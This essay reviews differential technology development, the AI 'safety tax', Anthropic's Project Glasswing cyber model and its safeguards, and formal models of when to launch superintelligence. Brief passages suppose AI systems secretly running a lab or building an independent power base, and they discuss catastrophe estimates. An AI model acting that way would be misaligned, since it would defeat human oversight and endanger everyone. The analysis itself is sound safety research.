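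Sandberg also thinks it helps to have many independent funders, because only one of them has to recognise a good protective technology for it to be funded. If each of ten funders independently misjudges a project 10% of the time, a good project will almost certainly find a backer, but a harmful project that looks protective has a 65% chance of finding one too (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). More funders therefore help only if they check one another's judgements, as Nielsen recommends. He wants independent people to reassess regularly whether a line of work is protective, and suggests studying which past technologies had surprising effects. For example, refrigerator makers replaced ammonia with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were safer for owners but damaged the ozone layer.

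The refrigerator example also shows which protections need outside support. Nielsen observes that markets are good at safety when a product harms its customers quickly and visibly. After several crashes of the first commercial jet, the de Havilland Comet, other manufacturers soon learned to make much safer aircraft. Markets do much worse when the harm is slow, hard to measure or borne by other people. Someone unsure whether a protection deserves support can ask whether customers would pay for it anyway.

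### Is it easier to speed things up or slow them down?

Sandberg finds that no ban he examined was completely effective, but that bans tend to work better when few people want the technology, when it needs large and visible facilities, or when one body can make and enforce the decision. In 1995, an international agreement banned laser weapons designed to blind people. No army had yet used one in battle, and there seems to be little interest in building them.

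Nielsen thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly in 2002. An imperfect ban can still be useful, just as a house lock is worth having even though it won't stop a determined burglar. A technology can also be easier to hold back when it has a single supplier. The Dutch company ASML has an effective monopoly on advanced machines for printing computer chips, and the US government has pressed it to restrict sales to China. Nielsen thinks a rival might take well over a decade to catch up. A delay that long could change the order in which technologies arrive.

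People can often speed up a protective technology without everyone's consent, but they can't hold back a dangerous one if somebody else carries on. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) makes this argument and adds that slowing other people's work creates opponents. But speeding up a technology can be expensive. According to Sandberg, the Manhattan and Apollo programmes probably brought their technologies forward by a decade or more, but each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. Solar power is a more encouraging example, since the price of modules has fallen by about 20% each time the total shipped has doubled.

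Encryption may be the best example of deliberately changing the order in which technologies arrive. A powerful enough quantum computer could break nearly all the encryption in use when Sandberg wrote. Researchers saw this coming, and government agencies and companies such as Google have been trying to put resistant methods in place before such a computer exists. This is an unusually easy case because the threat is specific, the protection acts on it directly, and hardly anybody objects to better encryption.

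### Speeding up the protective uses of AI

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) that people should speed up the development of certain uses of AI. They recommend tools that help people understand what is coming, such as forecasting systems. Tools for negotiating agreements and checking that countries keep them could make it easier to act on that understanding. Other tools would address specific dangers, for instance by automating AI safety research, improving information security or detecting new pathogens.

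AI companies will develop many of these tools anyway, so the question is how much sooner anyone could make them available. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think the gain might be only weeks or months for the most profitable uses, but many months or even years for neglected ones. People could collect training data for a task before models are good enough to do it, build tests that measure success, design the software around the model, and persuade institutions to adopt the tools. Once AI does much of the research, persuading companies to spend computing power on protective work may matter most.

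Getting a technology a few months sooner would seldom have mattered in the past, but it might if AI makes everything happen faster. Suppose a protection is equally likely to arrive at any time from two years before the danger it guards against to two years after. Developing the protection three months sooner would put it ahead of the danger only if it would otherwise have been less than three months late. The chance of that is 3 in 48, or about 6%. If faster progress narrowed the range to six months either way, the chance would rise to 3 in 12, or 25%. But gaining three months would probably be harder too, because other people could use AI to do the same work quickly and cheaply.

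Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept this difficulty. They also acknowledge that the market may replace the work philanthropists pay for, and that new kinds of AI may make old tools useless. They suggest choosing tools the market neglects and aiming for gains that arrive at a crucial time, even if they don't last. Some tools could themselves be dangerous. For example, better coordination might help a small group take power.

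Somebody who wants AI to arrive later may also worry that building more AI tools will speed up AI progress. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think a negotiation tool would have almost no effect on that progress, since it is far from the main line of AI research. Automating safety research could have a larger effect, because the methods might carry over to research on making AI more powerful. Automated safety research is therefore dual-use in Steiner's sense, and its supporters have to weigh the benefit of having it early against the preparation people would have done if AI had come later. The case for a pathogen detector is much simpler, so it is hard to assess as a whole the recommendation that around 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on AI tools.

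### How the cost of safety changes as AI does the research

*AI safety tax dynamics* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) points out that AI, unlike most protective technologies, changes how fast people can develop other protections. The safety tax is the amount that developers have to invest to keep a technology safe. The tax rises if AI automates research on making systems more capable before it automates safety research, and falls if safety research comes first.

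Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI stays safe if developers do one unit of safety work for every four units of capability work, which requires 20% of their researchers to work on safety. AI then makes capability researchers ten times as productive and safety researchers twice as productive. To keep the same ratio, developers would need 56% of their researchers to work on safety. If the gains were reversed, they would need only about 5%. A company might assign 5% of its researchers to safety but refuse to assign 56%, especially if a rival was close behind.

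Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to be highest when AI is mildly or moderately superintelligent. Systems about as capable as humans would struggle to build an independent power base or secretly run a leading AI laboratory. By the time AI is far more capable than that, earlier systems will probably have worked out much of the theory of making AI safe. In between, AI may be superhuman at some kinds of research and poor at others. It is likely to be better at capability research, because engineers can measure the results more easily, while good safety research may require a kind of philosophical judgement.

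A reader, Will Aldred, doubted that this judgement would come by default. Models had improved most in subjects with clearly right and wrong answers, and philosophy has few of those. He gave a 30 or 40% chance that, without special effort from its developers, a superintelligence would be competent enough at philosophy to avoid a catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt answered that safety research mostly needs good reasoning about factual questions that nobody can test yet, which is less demanding. Developers could train this on small problems whose answers they already know. That seems plausible, though an AI could do well on small problems and still reason badly about a system unlike any that came before it.

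If the safety tax does peak in the middle, tools that help companies and governments agree are most useful before then, because an agreement could let them all accept a high tax without falling behind one another. Cotton-Barratt isn't very confident about where the peak is. But starting early to automate safety research makes sense wherever it is, as long as the work doesn't speed up capability research more than safety research.

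### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start over attackers. It had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company did not plan to release the model to everyone, but would let partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations, use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage.

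Mythos Preview resembles P in the four-technology tree, because attackers and defenders can both use it. Anthropic changed who could use it first rather than the order of invention, which is why IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes the project as a "differential access program". A developer can do this only while it is ahead of its rivals and controls who uses its model.

By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was inviting about 150 more organisations to join, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The main obstacle had become checking, reporting and fixing flaws rather than finding them. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. It said it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that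 had.

That was on 2 June. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that this was less than three months after the company had judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient. The interval was nine weeks. Fable 5 has safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic also released the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, as Mythos 5, to a small number of trusted partners. The US government later ordered the company to suspend access to both versions, and Anthropic has since restored it.

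How long the defenders' head start lasted depends on the safeguards. If they worked, attackers still couldn't use the most dangerous abilities after 9 June, and the head start would last until a rival released a comparable model without such safeguards. If attackers could get around them, the head start lasted only nine weeks, which isn't long for organisations to check a flaw, write a fix and get everyone to install it.

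Some people suspected Anthropic of exaggerating what Mythos Preview could do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence, separating the skill of finding flaws from that of exploiting them. Across about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

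The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but organisations were also spending far more to look for them. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. The main improvements were probably fewer false alarms overall and better judgement about which flaws were serious, both of which save people time.

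If this is right, software companies could have started earlier by paying for a large search for flaws with older models and fixing much of what they found before Mythos Preview existed. That would have been like working on Q before P. Attackers could have used the older models too, but would have found it harder to exploit the flaws they discovered because those models were worse at turning flaws into attacks.

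None of these figures measures how many attacks the head start prevented. The number of flaws found is a poor guide, because a flaw remains dangerous until people install the fix. Anthropic still restricts access by type of user. In October 2026 it introduced three levels of access for security professionals who meet its requirements, and moved the members of Project Glasswing into one of them.

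## When does waiting raise humanity's chance of survival?

Even if people developed every protective technology in the right order, they would still have to decide how long to keep making superintelligence safer before launching it. On the impersonal view, which also counts future lives whose existence depends on what people choose, waiting seems to lose an enormous amount of value. Bostrom estimated this loss in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Stars are already burning with nobody using their energy, which could have supported worthwhile lives.

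Bostrom started from the roughly 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. If ten billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster could support 10²³ people at a time, and each second of delay would prevent more than ten trillion lives. The number is far larger if future minds can run on computers. Bostrom assumed that one star could power 10⁴² operations a second and that simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷, so each star could support 10²⁵ minds and each second of delay would prevent about 10²⁹ lives.

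Despite these numbers, Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because the huge number of lives lost to delay is a tiny share of what humanity could still have. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would use up only 1% of the first billion. Lowering existential risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years. The expansion of the universe hardly changes this, because the few galaxies it carries permanently out of reach each year make up only about one part in five billion of the space within reach.

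(Writers who mention "astronomical waste" today often mean what humanity would lose by failing to expand at all, as the reference entry *Astronomical waste* points out. Bostrom meant the cost of delay.)

On this reasoning, the main drawback of waiting is the chance that something destroys humanity in the meantime. People alive today have more to lose by waiting, since many would die of old age before the launch, but on the impersonal view their deaths matter very little compared with the whole future.

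### Binder's model

In Binder's 2021 model, the only goal is to maximise the chance of reaching a "win-state". Humanity reaches it by launching a superintelligence that does what people want and helps them achieve their full potential, and everyone dies if the launch fails.

Let λ be the background hazard rate before launch, p(T) the chance that humanity survives until time T, and s(T) the chance that a launch at T succeeds. The chance of reaching the win-state is

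W(T) = p(T) · s(T).

Since dp/dT = −λp, the product rule gives

dW/dT = p · (ds/dT − λs).

Waiting a little longer therefore helps as long as (ds/dT)/s, the proportional gain in the chance of success, is greater than λ, the background hazard rate. The best date comes when the two are equal. The gain is measured proportionally because a launch can succeed only if humanity survives to attempt it. If a year's work raises the chance of success from 50% to 51%, that is a 2% improvement, which justifies accepting a background risk of up to about 2% over that year.

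Binder then assumes that λ is constant and that the step risk r falls at a constant rate δ, so r(T) = r₀e^(−δT). The chance of success is 1 − r, and it grows at the rate δr. At the best date,

δr/(1 − r) = λ, so δr = λ − λr, and r\* = λ/(λ + δ).

People should launch when the step risk has fallen to r\*. The starting risk r₀ doesn't affect this threshold, only the time it takes to reach it, T\* = (1/δ) · ln(r₀/r\*). If the starting risk is already below the threshold, they should launch at once.

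### Two worked cases

Suppose the step risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, the threshold is 0.001/0.101, or about 1%, and the wait is 10 × ln(0.2/0.0099), or about 30 years. With a background hazard of 1% a year, the threshold is 0.01/0.11, or about 9%, and the wait is about 8 years.

| Wait before launch | Step risk at launch | Chance of success, background 0.1% a year | Chance of success, background 1% a year |
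|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 8 years | 9% | 90% | 84% |
| 30 years | 1% | 96% | 73% |
| 100 years | almost 0% | 90% | 37% |

The best wait raises the chance of success by 16 percentage points in the safer world but by only 4 in the more dangerous one. Misjudging the background hazard can lower the chance by more than that. Someone who waits 30 years because they think the hazard is 0.1%, when it is really 1%, has a 73% chance of success, which is lower than if they had launched at once. In the more dangerous world, waiting more than about 19 years is worse than not waiting at all.

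The exact date matters much less if the hazard is known to be low. At 0.1% a year, launching after 20 years or after 40 still gives a chance of more than 95%. (Binder adds that a government worried about its own survival would use a higher λ and so accept a riskier launch.)

### How large is the background risk, and does it stay the same?

The risk from natural dangers is much lower than either figure. *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years, which would be extremely unlikely if the natural extinction rate were high. From this, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) concluded in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* that the yearly chance of natural extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000.

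Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether the record might be misleading because only a species that has survived can look back on its own history. They found that this effect usually changes the limits by less than a factor of two. The exception, which they consider implausible, is if humans needed a nearly fixed and very long time to develop science.

If the hazard were 1 in 87,000 a year, the best wait in the example would be about 75 years. But the limit doesn't cover dangers that people have created, which are probably much larger. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* gives estimates, collected by Sandberg and Bostrom, that put the chance of human extinction before 2100 at 2% from an engineered pandemic and 0.05% from a natural one. Ord's figures for everything except AI average slightly less than 0.1% a year, so the safer case is close to his view, and a hazard of 1% a year would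 be far more pessimistic.

The hazard is also unlikely to stay constant, because new technologies keep creating new dangers. Bostrom thinks the hazard may rise just as AGI becomes achievable, for example if the higher stakes lead to a major war.

If the hazard changes over time, Binder's condition still works with λ(T) in place of λ. Suppose the hazard is 0.1% a year for 15 years, then a new weapon raises it permanently to 1%. When the weapon arrives, the step risk is about 4.5%, and another year of work would improve the chance of success by just under 0.5%. That gain is greater than a background risk of 0.1% but less than one of 1%, so the best time to launch is just as the weapon arrives. Launching then gives a 94% chance of success, compared with 84% for waiting the original 30 years.

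The condition compares each date only with the dates next to it, so it is not enough when the danger is brief. Suppose a dangerous transition in year 15 carries a one-off risk, after which the hazard returns to 0.1%. The choice is then between launching just before the transition and waiting through it to launch in year 30. On these numbers, waiting is better only if the one-off risk is below about 2%.

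Whether waiting helps also depends on what else people delay. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) points out that natural extinction risk is small, so progress can't reduce it much, whereas progress seems to be adding larger human-made risks. If people delay superintelligence while biotechnology and other fields advance, they face the new dangers without its help. If they slow down all dangerous technologies together, most of those dangers are delayed too. The remaining state risks in Ord's estimates total only about 0.003% a year, which would make the best wait about 65 years.

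### Does time make superintelligence safer?

Binder's model has the step risk fall with time alone, but in reality it falls because people do useful work, and the amount of work makes a large difference. In the more dangerous world, where the hazard is 1% a year, the best wait gives an 89% chance of success if the step risk falls by 20% a year, and 84% if it falls by 10%. If it falls by 5%, the chance is just over 80%, which is hardly better than launching at once. If it falls by less than 4% a year, waiting isn't worthwhile.

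Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, makes this dependence explicit with a model of an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, research on more capable AI and safety research. The value of pausing for a month is

v = mA − w,

where *m* is how much safety knowledge the month produces, measured by the share of later hazard it removes, *A* is the total hazard still ahead, and *w* is the hazard added by waiting. This generalises Binder's condition. For a small step risk, the hazard ahead is about *r*, so the gain from waiting is about δ*r* and the cost is λ. But in Gan's model the danger during the wait comes from the AI systems already in use.

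Gan's example uses judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It assumes that, at full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way, which is a total hazard of ln 4, or 1.39. Pausing for a month at the start adds 0.002 to the hazard and removes about 0.12. By month 16, a pause does more harm than good, because the AI in use has become dangerous and there is little development left that a pause could make safer.

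The benefit also depends on what the company does during the pause. Moving the computers it uses for capability research to safety work makes the first month about twice as valuable, while giving all the research computers to customers makes it about half as valuable. If safety research achieves nothing, a pause only adds risk.

This doesn't establish that pausing early would work so well, because Gan assumed how productive safety research would be. The AI Futures Project judged that having outside assessors estimate each company's risk, and a government cap it, would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan assumed that a year's pause at the start would have the same effect as these rules, and set the productivity to match. As Gan acknowledges, nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. This is probably the most important unknown in any argument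 for waiting.

The rate of progress may also change. Bostrom expects moderate progress before AGI exists, then a burst lasting weeks or months once researchers can study the actual system. After that, he expects roughly another year of fast progress, followed by slow and eventually very slow progress. If so, people who consider only current progress could launch just before the burst. Once progress has slowed, Binder's condition is a reasonable test of when to stop. With a step risk of 5% and a background hazard of 0.1% a year, more work is worthwhile as long as it lowers the step risk by at least 1.9% a year.

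### Launching in stages

Binder treats the launch as a single event, so nobody gets protection until the system is in full use. Deploying weaker systems first could change the background hazard before the main launch. Suppose a weaker system has a 1% step risk of its own but halves a background hazard of 1% a year. The best wait before the full launch then rises from 8 years to about 14, and the overall chance of success rises from 84% to 88%.

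The weaker systems could instead make the world more dangerous. If they doubled the hazard to 2% a year, the best wait would be less than two years and would barely improve on launching at once. The value of waiting therefore depends heavily on whether early systems mainly help people defend themselves, which may well differ between a tool that detects new pathogens and one that designs them.

Launching in stages also lets people stop if an early system behaves badly, whereas a fixed date requires them to predict the step risk years ahead. This helps only if the early system's failures are survivable and resemble the later system's.

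### Are all successes equally good?

Binder's model gives every successful launch the same value. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes surviving (avoiding a future with almost no value) from flourishing (how good the future is expected to be if humanity survives). MacAskill (2025, *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*) gives an example in which humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and, if it survives, achieves only 10% of the best feasible value. The expected value is then 8% of the best. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, and so would raising the value of the future if humanity survives from 10% to 12.5%.

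This could change the best date considerably. Let V(T) be the value of a successful launch at T. The aim is then to maximise p · s · V, and the best date comes when

(ds/dT)/s + (dV/dT)/V = λ.

If better institutions or more careful thought raised V from 10% to 10.01% in a year, that 0.1% relative improvement would justify a background hazard of 0.1% for the year, even if the launch became no safer. But V could also fall, because a long wait might let a dictatorship become established or give a small group time to secure control of the technology. In that case, it would be better to launch sooner. There seems to be no good evidence about whether V is more likely to rise or fall, so the model gives much less guidance to someone who cares mainly about the quality of the future than to someone who cares only about survival.

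Binder leaves out failures worse than extinction, such as futures with suffering on a vast scale. If a bad launch could lead to such a future, people should demand a lower step risk, unless waiting would make such futures just as likely.

The model also assumes that success ends all further danger. According to Harris's summary of a paper by David Thorstad, the case for reducing existential risk is, surprisingly, stronger when the risk is lower. If humanity gets through this century but faces similar dangers in every later one, it probably won't last long enough to settle many galaxies. With a permanent hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity would last only 1,000 years on average. Lowering today's risk by one percentage point would then add about ten years to that average, instead of the ten million or more in Bostrom's argument. Superintelligence has such a high value in these calculations largely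 because they assume it would bring the hazard close to zero.

### Why a permanent risk means launching eventually

With a constant background hazard λ, people in Binder's model should always launch eventually, however dangerous the system is. The chance of surviving until time T is e^(−λT), which falls towards zero, so a civilization that never launches is certain to perish, and even a tiny chance of success is better. If the step risk were 99% and nobody could reduce it, it would be best to launch immediately.

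It also never makes sense to wait longer than ln(1/s(0))/λ, where s(0) is the chance of success if the launch happens today. The chance of success after a wait of T years can't be greater than the chance of surviving that long, e^(−λT), and past this limit that chance is lower than s(0). If a launch today has an 80% chance of success, the limit is 223 years with a hazard of 0.1% a year and 22 years with a hazard of 1% a year, even if safety research could eventually remove the step risk entirely.

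This argument fails if the world can reach a safe steady state, in which the hazard falls fast enough that humanity might survive forever without superintelligence. Suppose the hazard starts at 0.1% a year and halves every 50 years. The total future hazard is then 0.001 × 50/ln 2, or about 0.07, so the chance of surviving forever is e^(−0.07), or about 93%.

Whether to launch at all also depends on how good a safe world without superintelligence would be. If its value is a fraction *v* of the value of a successful launch, launching now is better than never launching only if s > v · e^(−H). Binder in effect sets *v* to zero, because only a successful launch counts as a win. If a safe world without superintelligence were just as good as a successful launch, never launching would be better than any launch with a step risk above about 7%. If it were half as good, launching would be better at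 any step risk up to about 53%. So two people could agree about every danger and still disagree about whether to launch, because one of them thinks humanity could achieve most of what matters without superintelligence.

Waiting can add little risk even in a world that isn't perfectly safe. If only natural hazards remained, with a 1 in 87,000 chance of causing extinction each year, the risk over a thousand-year wait would be about 1%. In most cases people wouldn't need to wait nearly that long. If the step risk keeps falling by 10% a year, each tenfold reduction in the background hazard adds only about 23 years to the best wait. A very long wait makes sense mainly if safety progress is slow, or if it stalls while the step risk is still high and people have some hope of restarting it.

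A safe state is hard to reach. Stopping all research would prevent new dangers, but nuclear weapons would remain and people couldn't develop better defences against them. Continuing research would allow better defences but might also produce new weapons. The surveillance and global governance that Bostrom considered might control both existing and new dangers, but they could also make a bad government permanent, which could itself be an existential catastrophe.

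## How long should people alive today want to wait for superintelligence?

Waiting thirty years to launch superintelligence more safely may do humanity as a whole very little harm, but about 170,000 people die every day, mostly from aging and disease, which a superintelligence might be able to cure. In his 2026 paper on optimal timing, Bostrom calculates how long to wait on the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist or will exist whatever is chosen. He leaves out future generations and what he calls "arcane" matters, such as the possibility that we live in a simulation.

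### Launching now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching a superintelligence immediately and never launching one. Life expectancy at birth is about 73 years worldwide and the median person is a little over 30, so he gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. He assumes that a successful launch would bring medicine good enough to keep everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

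(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

More generally, let m₀ be the yearly hazard of dying before the launch and m₁ the hazard after a successful one, so that life expectancy is 1/m₀ or 1/m₁. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. An immediate launch then raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

x < 1 − (q₀ · m₁)/(q₁ · m₀).

| Average years left after a successful launch | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
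|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

If superintelligence adds only 20 years (second row), the threshold is much lower, but still higher than most people would expect.

The 97% figure is the chance that everyone dies, not the chance that the AI has the wrong goals. Bostrom thinks an AI with the wrong goals might leave some people alive, so the tolerable chance of building one could be even higher. He does not claim that people should accept a 97% risk. When a critic read the paper that way, Bostrom replied that the simple model only shows when a launch raises life expectancy and leaves out much that matters.

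The critic had noticed a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk to be read as the expected fraction of humanity that dies. On that reading, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous, yet the first is arguably worse because it would probably end humanity. Bostrom answered that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, even with the same numbers, and that the lottery produces very unequal outcomes. Both points are reasonable, but they also count against judging a launch by life expectancy alone.

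Average life expectancy also doesn't show who gets the extra years. Suppose only 3% of the survivors received the new medicine and everyone else still had 40 years left. The average would be about 81 years, so a launch with a 50% chance of killing everyone would still raise it slightly, although 97% of people would be risking their lives without gaining any extra years. The model assumes that everyone would benefit, which several readers doubted.

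Others objected that some outcomes could be worse than death. For instance, powerful people might use an obedient superintelligence to dominate everyone else forever. If one failure in ten led to lives as long as those that follow success, and as bad as those are good, the threshold would drop from 97% to 88%. If every failure did, it would drop to 49%.

### When waiting makes the launch safer

Now suppose, as in Binder's model, that the risk falls while people wait. Let p₀ be the risk of launching today and *g* the fraction of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year. The risk at time *t* is then P(t) = p₀e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g). Bostrom writes the average person's remaining years as

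E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) · (1 − P(t))/m₁.

The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second is the time they live afterwards, multiplied by the chance that they are still alive at the launch and that it succeeds. Setting the derivative to zero gives the risk at which to launch, P\*, and the best wait, t\*:

P\* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r) and t\* = (1/r) · ln(p₀/P\*).

This is nearly Binder's condition, with each person's own mortality in place of the hazard to humanity. The small correction m₁ appears because people can still die after a successful launch. A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a hazard of 2.5% a year, 25 times the 0.1% in the safer of the two worlds considered earlier. For a step risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait for humanity's survival in that world was about 30 years, and the risk at launch was about 1%. For the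 average person alive today, on Bostrom's figures, the best wait is eight months and the risk at launch is 18.6%.

| Risk removed each year | Launch once the risk is below | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% | Starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | none | none | none | none |
| 0.1% | 93.4% | none | none | none | 16.9 years |
| 1% | 69.3% | none | none | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
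| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The figure of 31.4 years follows from the formula. Bostrom's own table has 14.3 there, apparently copied from the next cell.)

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If safety hardly improves, people who wait grow older and gain almost nothing. If it improves very fast, the risk soon becomes so small that further delay gains little. The best launch date is latest when progress is moderate. With a starting risk of 50%, the longest optimal wait is a little under ten years, and it occurs when researchers remove 7 or 8% of the risk each year. But if the risk starts at 99% and nothing can reduce it, the best choice is never to launch.

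Assuming a constant 2.5% annual risk of death makes waiting look worse than it is, at least for the first decade or so. It implies about 200 million deaths in the coming year, but at 170,000 deaths a day, the real number is about 62 million, or 0.76% of the world's population. Most people alive today are fairly young, and most of their deaths will come decades from now. Putting 0.76% into the formula lowers the launch threshold from 18.6% to about 6%. It also lengthens the best wait from eight months to about 11 years if the risk from launching starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. The true best wait would be somewhat shorter, because the risk of death rises as these people age, but it would still be about a decade.

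### Preferring years that come sooner

Some people care less about a year of life the further away it is, even if they are sure to live to see it. Economists call this pure time preference and represent it with a yearly discount rate, ρ. Bostrom tries rates of 1.5%, 3% and 5%. If life after the launch is no better than life now, only longer, the launch threshold becomes

P\* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + ρ + r).

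A higher discount rate ρ lowers the threshold and so delays the launch. Most of the benefit comes centuries later, so discounting shrinks it almost to nothing, while the years that people risk by launching come soon. If safety never improves, the highest risk worth accepting is 44% at a 3% discount rate, compared with 97% without discounting. Discounting can also make the best wait longer than a lifetime. If the risk starts at 80% and falls by only 0.1% a year, the best wait is 612 years.

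The effect can reverse if superintelligence also makes life better, because an impatient person then has a reason to want the better life soon. The table shows the best wait in years at each discount rate. The two figures for a rate of zero when life becomes twice as good come from setting ρ = 0 in Bostrom's formula, and the rest are from his tables.

| Case | 0% | 1.5% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
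| Life equally good, risk starts at 50%, falls by 10% a year | 9.4 | 10.4 | 11.3 | 12.5 |
| Life twice as good, risk starts at 50%, falls by 10% a year | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Life twice as good, risk starts at 80%, falls by 1% a year | 12.8 | 21.9 | 27.1 | 31.4 |

Bostrom explains that discounting favours an earlier launch when the improvement in quality is large enough. How large depends on safety progress, as the last two rows show. From his formula, discounting brings the launch forward if

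(q₁/q₀ − 1) · r > m₀ − m₁.

If researchers remove 10% of the risk each year, life needs to become only about 1.2 times as good for this to happen, compared with 3.4 times as good if they remove 1%. So impatience alone doesn't determine whether someone wants superintelligence sooner or later.

Other things equal, a better future after launch always favours launching earlier, but only up to a point. With a 3% discount rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year, even an infinitely good future would not justify launching at once if the risk were above 34%. A short wait improves the chance of reaching that future, and this matters more the better the future is.

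### Is the thousandth extra year worth as much as the first?

So far, a life of 1,400 years has counted as 35 times as valuable as one of 40 years. Few people value extra years like that. As Bostrom points out, most would refuse a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them on the spot. He represents this with a standard utility function from economics,

u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1 − γ),

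where *x* is a person's total of discounted, quality-adjusted years and a larger γ means that extra years lose value faster. He sets γ at 0.26, based on studies in health economics, and keeps the 3% discount rate and a life twice as good after the launch.

Aversion to risk makes the best waits longer, but not by much. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait rises from 6.7 years to 8.4. If it starts at 20%, the wait rises from zero to 1.1 years. In these cases, people would still launch at a risk of around 20%. Bostrom concludes that even substantial aversion to risk changes the overall results little.

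It isn't clear that 0.26 represents substantial risk aversion, though. Ignoring discounting, someone with that γ and 40 years left would accept a coin flip between dying instantly and living 102 more years, since 40 × 2^(1/0.74) ≈ 102. Many people would surely refuse. The studies behind the number were presumably about ordinary human lifespans, and how people value an extra decade may be a poor guide to how they would value an extra millennium.

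### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In these models, people can launch whenever they like, and safety improves at a steady rate. Neither assumption is realistic, so Bostrom divides the wait into the time before AGI exists and a deliberate pause afterwards. He expects a burst of safety progress at the start of the pause, because researchers could test the real system under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help with the work. The burst would fade as they solved the easier problems.

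The rates he uses for the pause are these:

- For the first 0.3 years, safety work removes risk at a rate of 70% a year.
- For the next year, the rate is 25%.
- For the next five years, it is 5% or 10%, depending on the scenario.
- After that, it is 2% forever.

On these figures, the first 3.6 months of a pause remove 30% of the risk, and the first 1.3 years remove 48%. The next five years, when risk falls by 5% a year, remove only 23% of the remaining risk. A short pause is therefore very valuable, but extending it for years adds much less.

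The next table assumes that AGI is five years away and that safety work removes 10% of the risk each year until then and in the later years of a pause. The launch times come from Bostrom's results, and the risks follow from his rates. In the last two columns, people can also make AGI arrive sooner.

| Risk of launching today | Best launch if AGI takes five years | Risk at launch | Best launch if people can speed up AGI | Risk at launch |
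|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | after 5.1 years | 2.5% | after 0.3 years | 3.5% |
| 20% | after 5.3 years | 8.2% | after 1.3 years | 10.5% |
| 50% | after 6.3 years | 15% | after 4.1 years | 20% |
| 80% | after 8.0 years | 21% | after 8.0 years | 21% |

This is the reasoning behind "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the second row, people who could have AGI immediately should develop it, then pause for 1.3 years to benefit from the burst of safety progress. They would give up five years of moderate progress before AGI but launch four years earlier. This adds 2.3 percentage points of risk, but on the model's figures about a tenth of people would otherwise die during those four years, so launching earlier is better for people alive today.

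On the impersonal view, accepting more than two percentage points of existential risk to save four years is a terrible choice, since Bostrom estimated in 2003 that one point outweighs ten million years of delay. A pause once AGI exists makes sense on both views, though it might be much longer on the impersonal one, but the case for hurrying to reach AGI depends heavily on counting only people who are alive now. Bostrom puts more weight on the pause, partly because competition and technical difficulty largely determine when AGI arrives, whereas company leaders or governments may be able to choose how long to hold it back.

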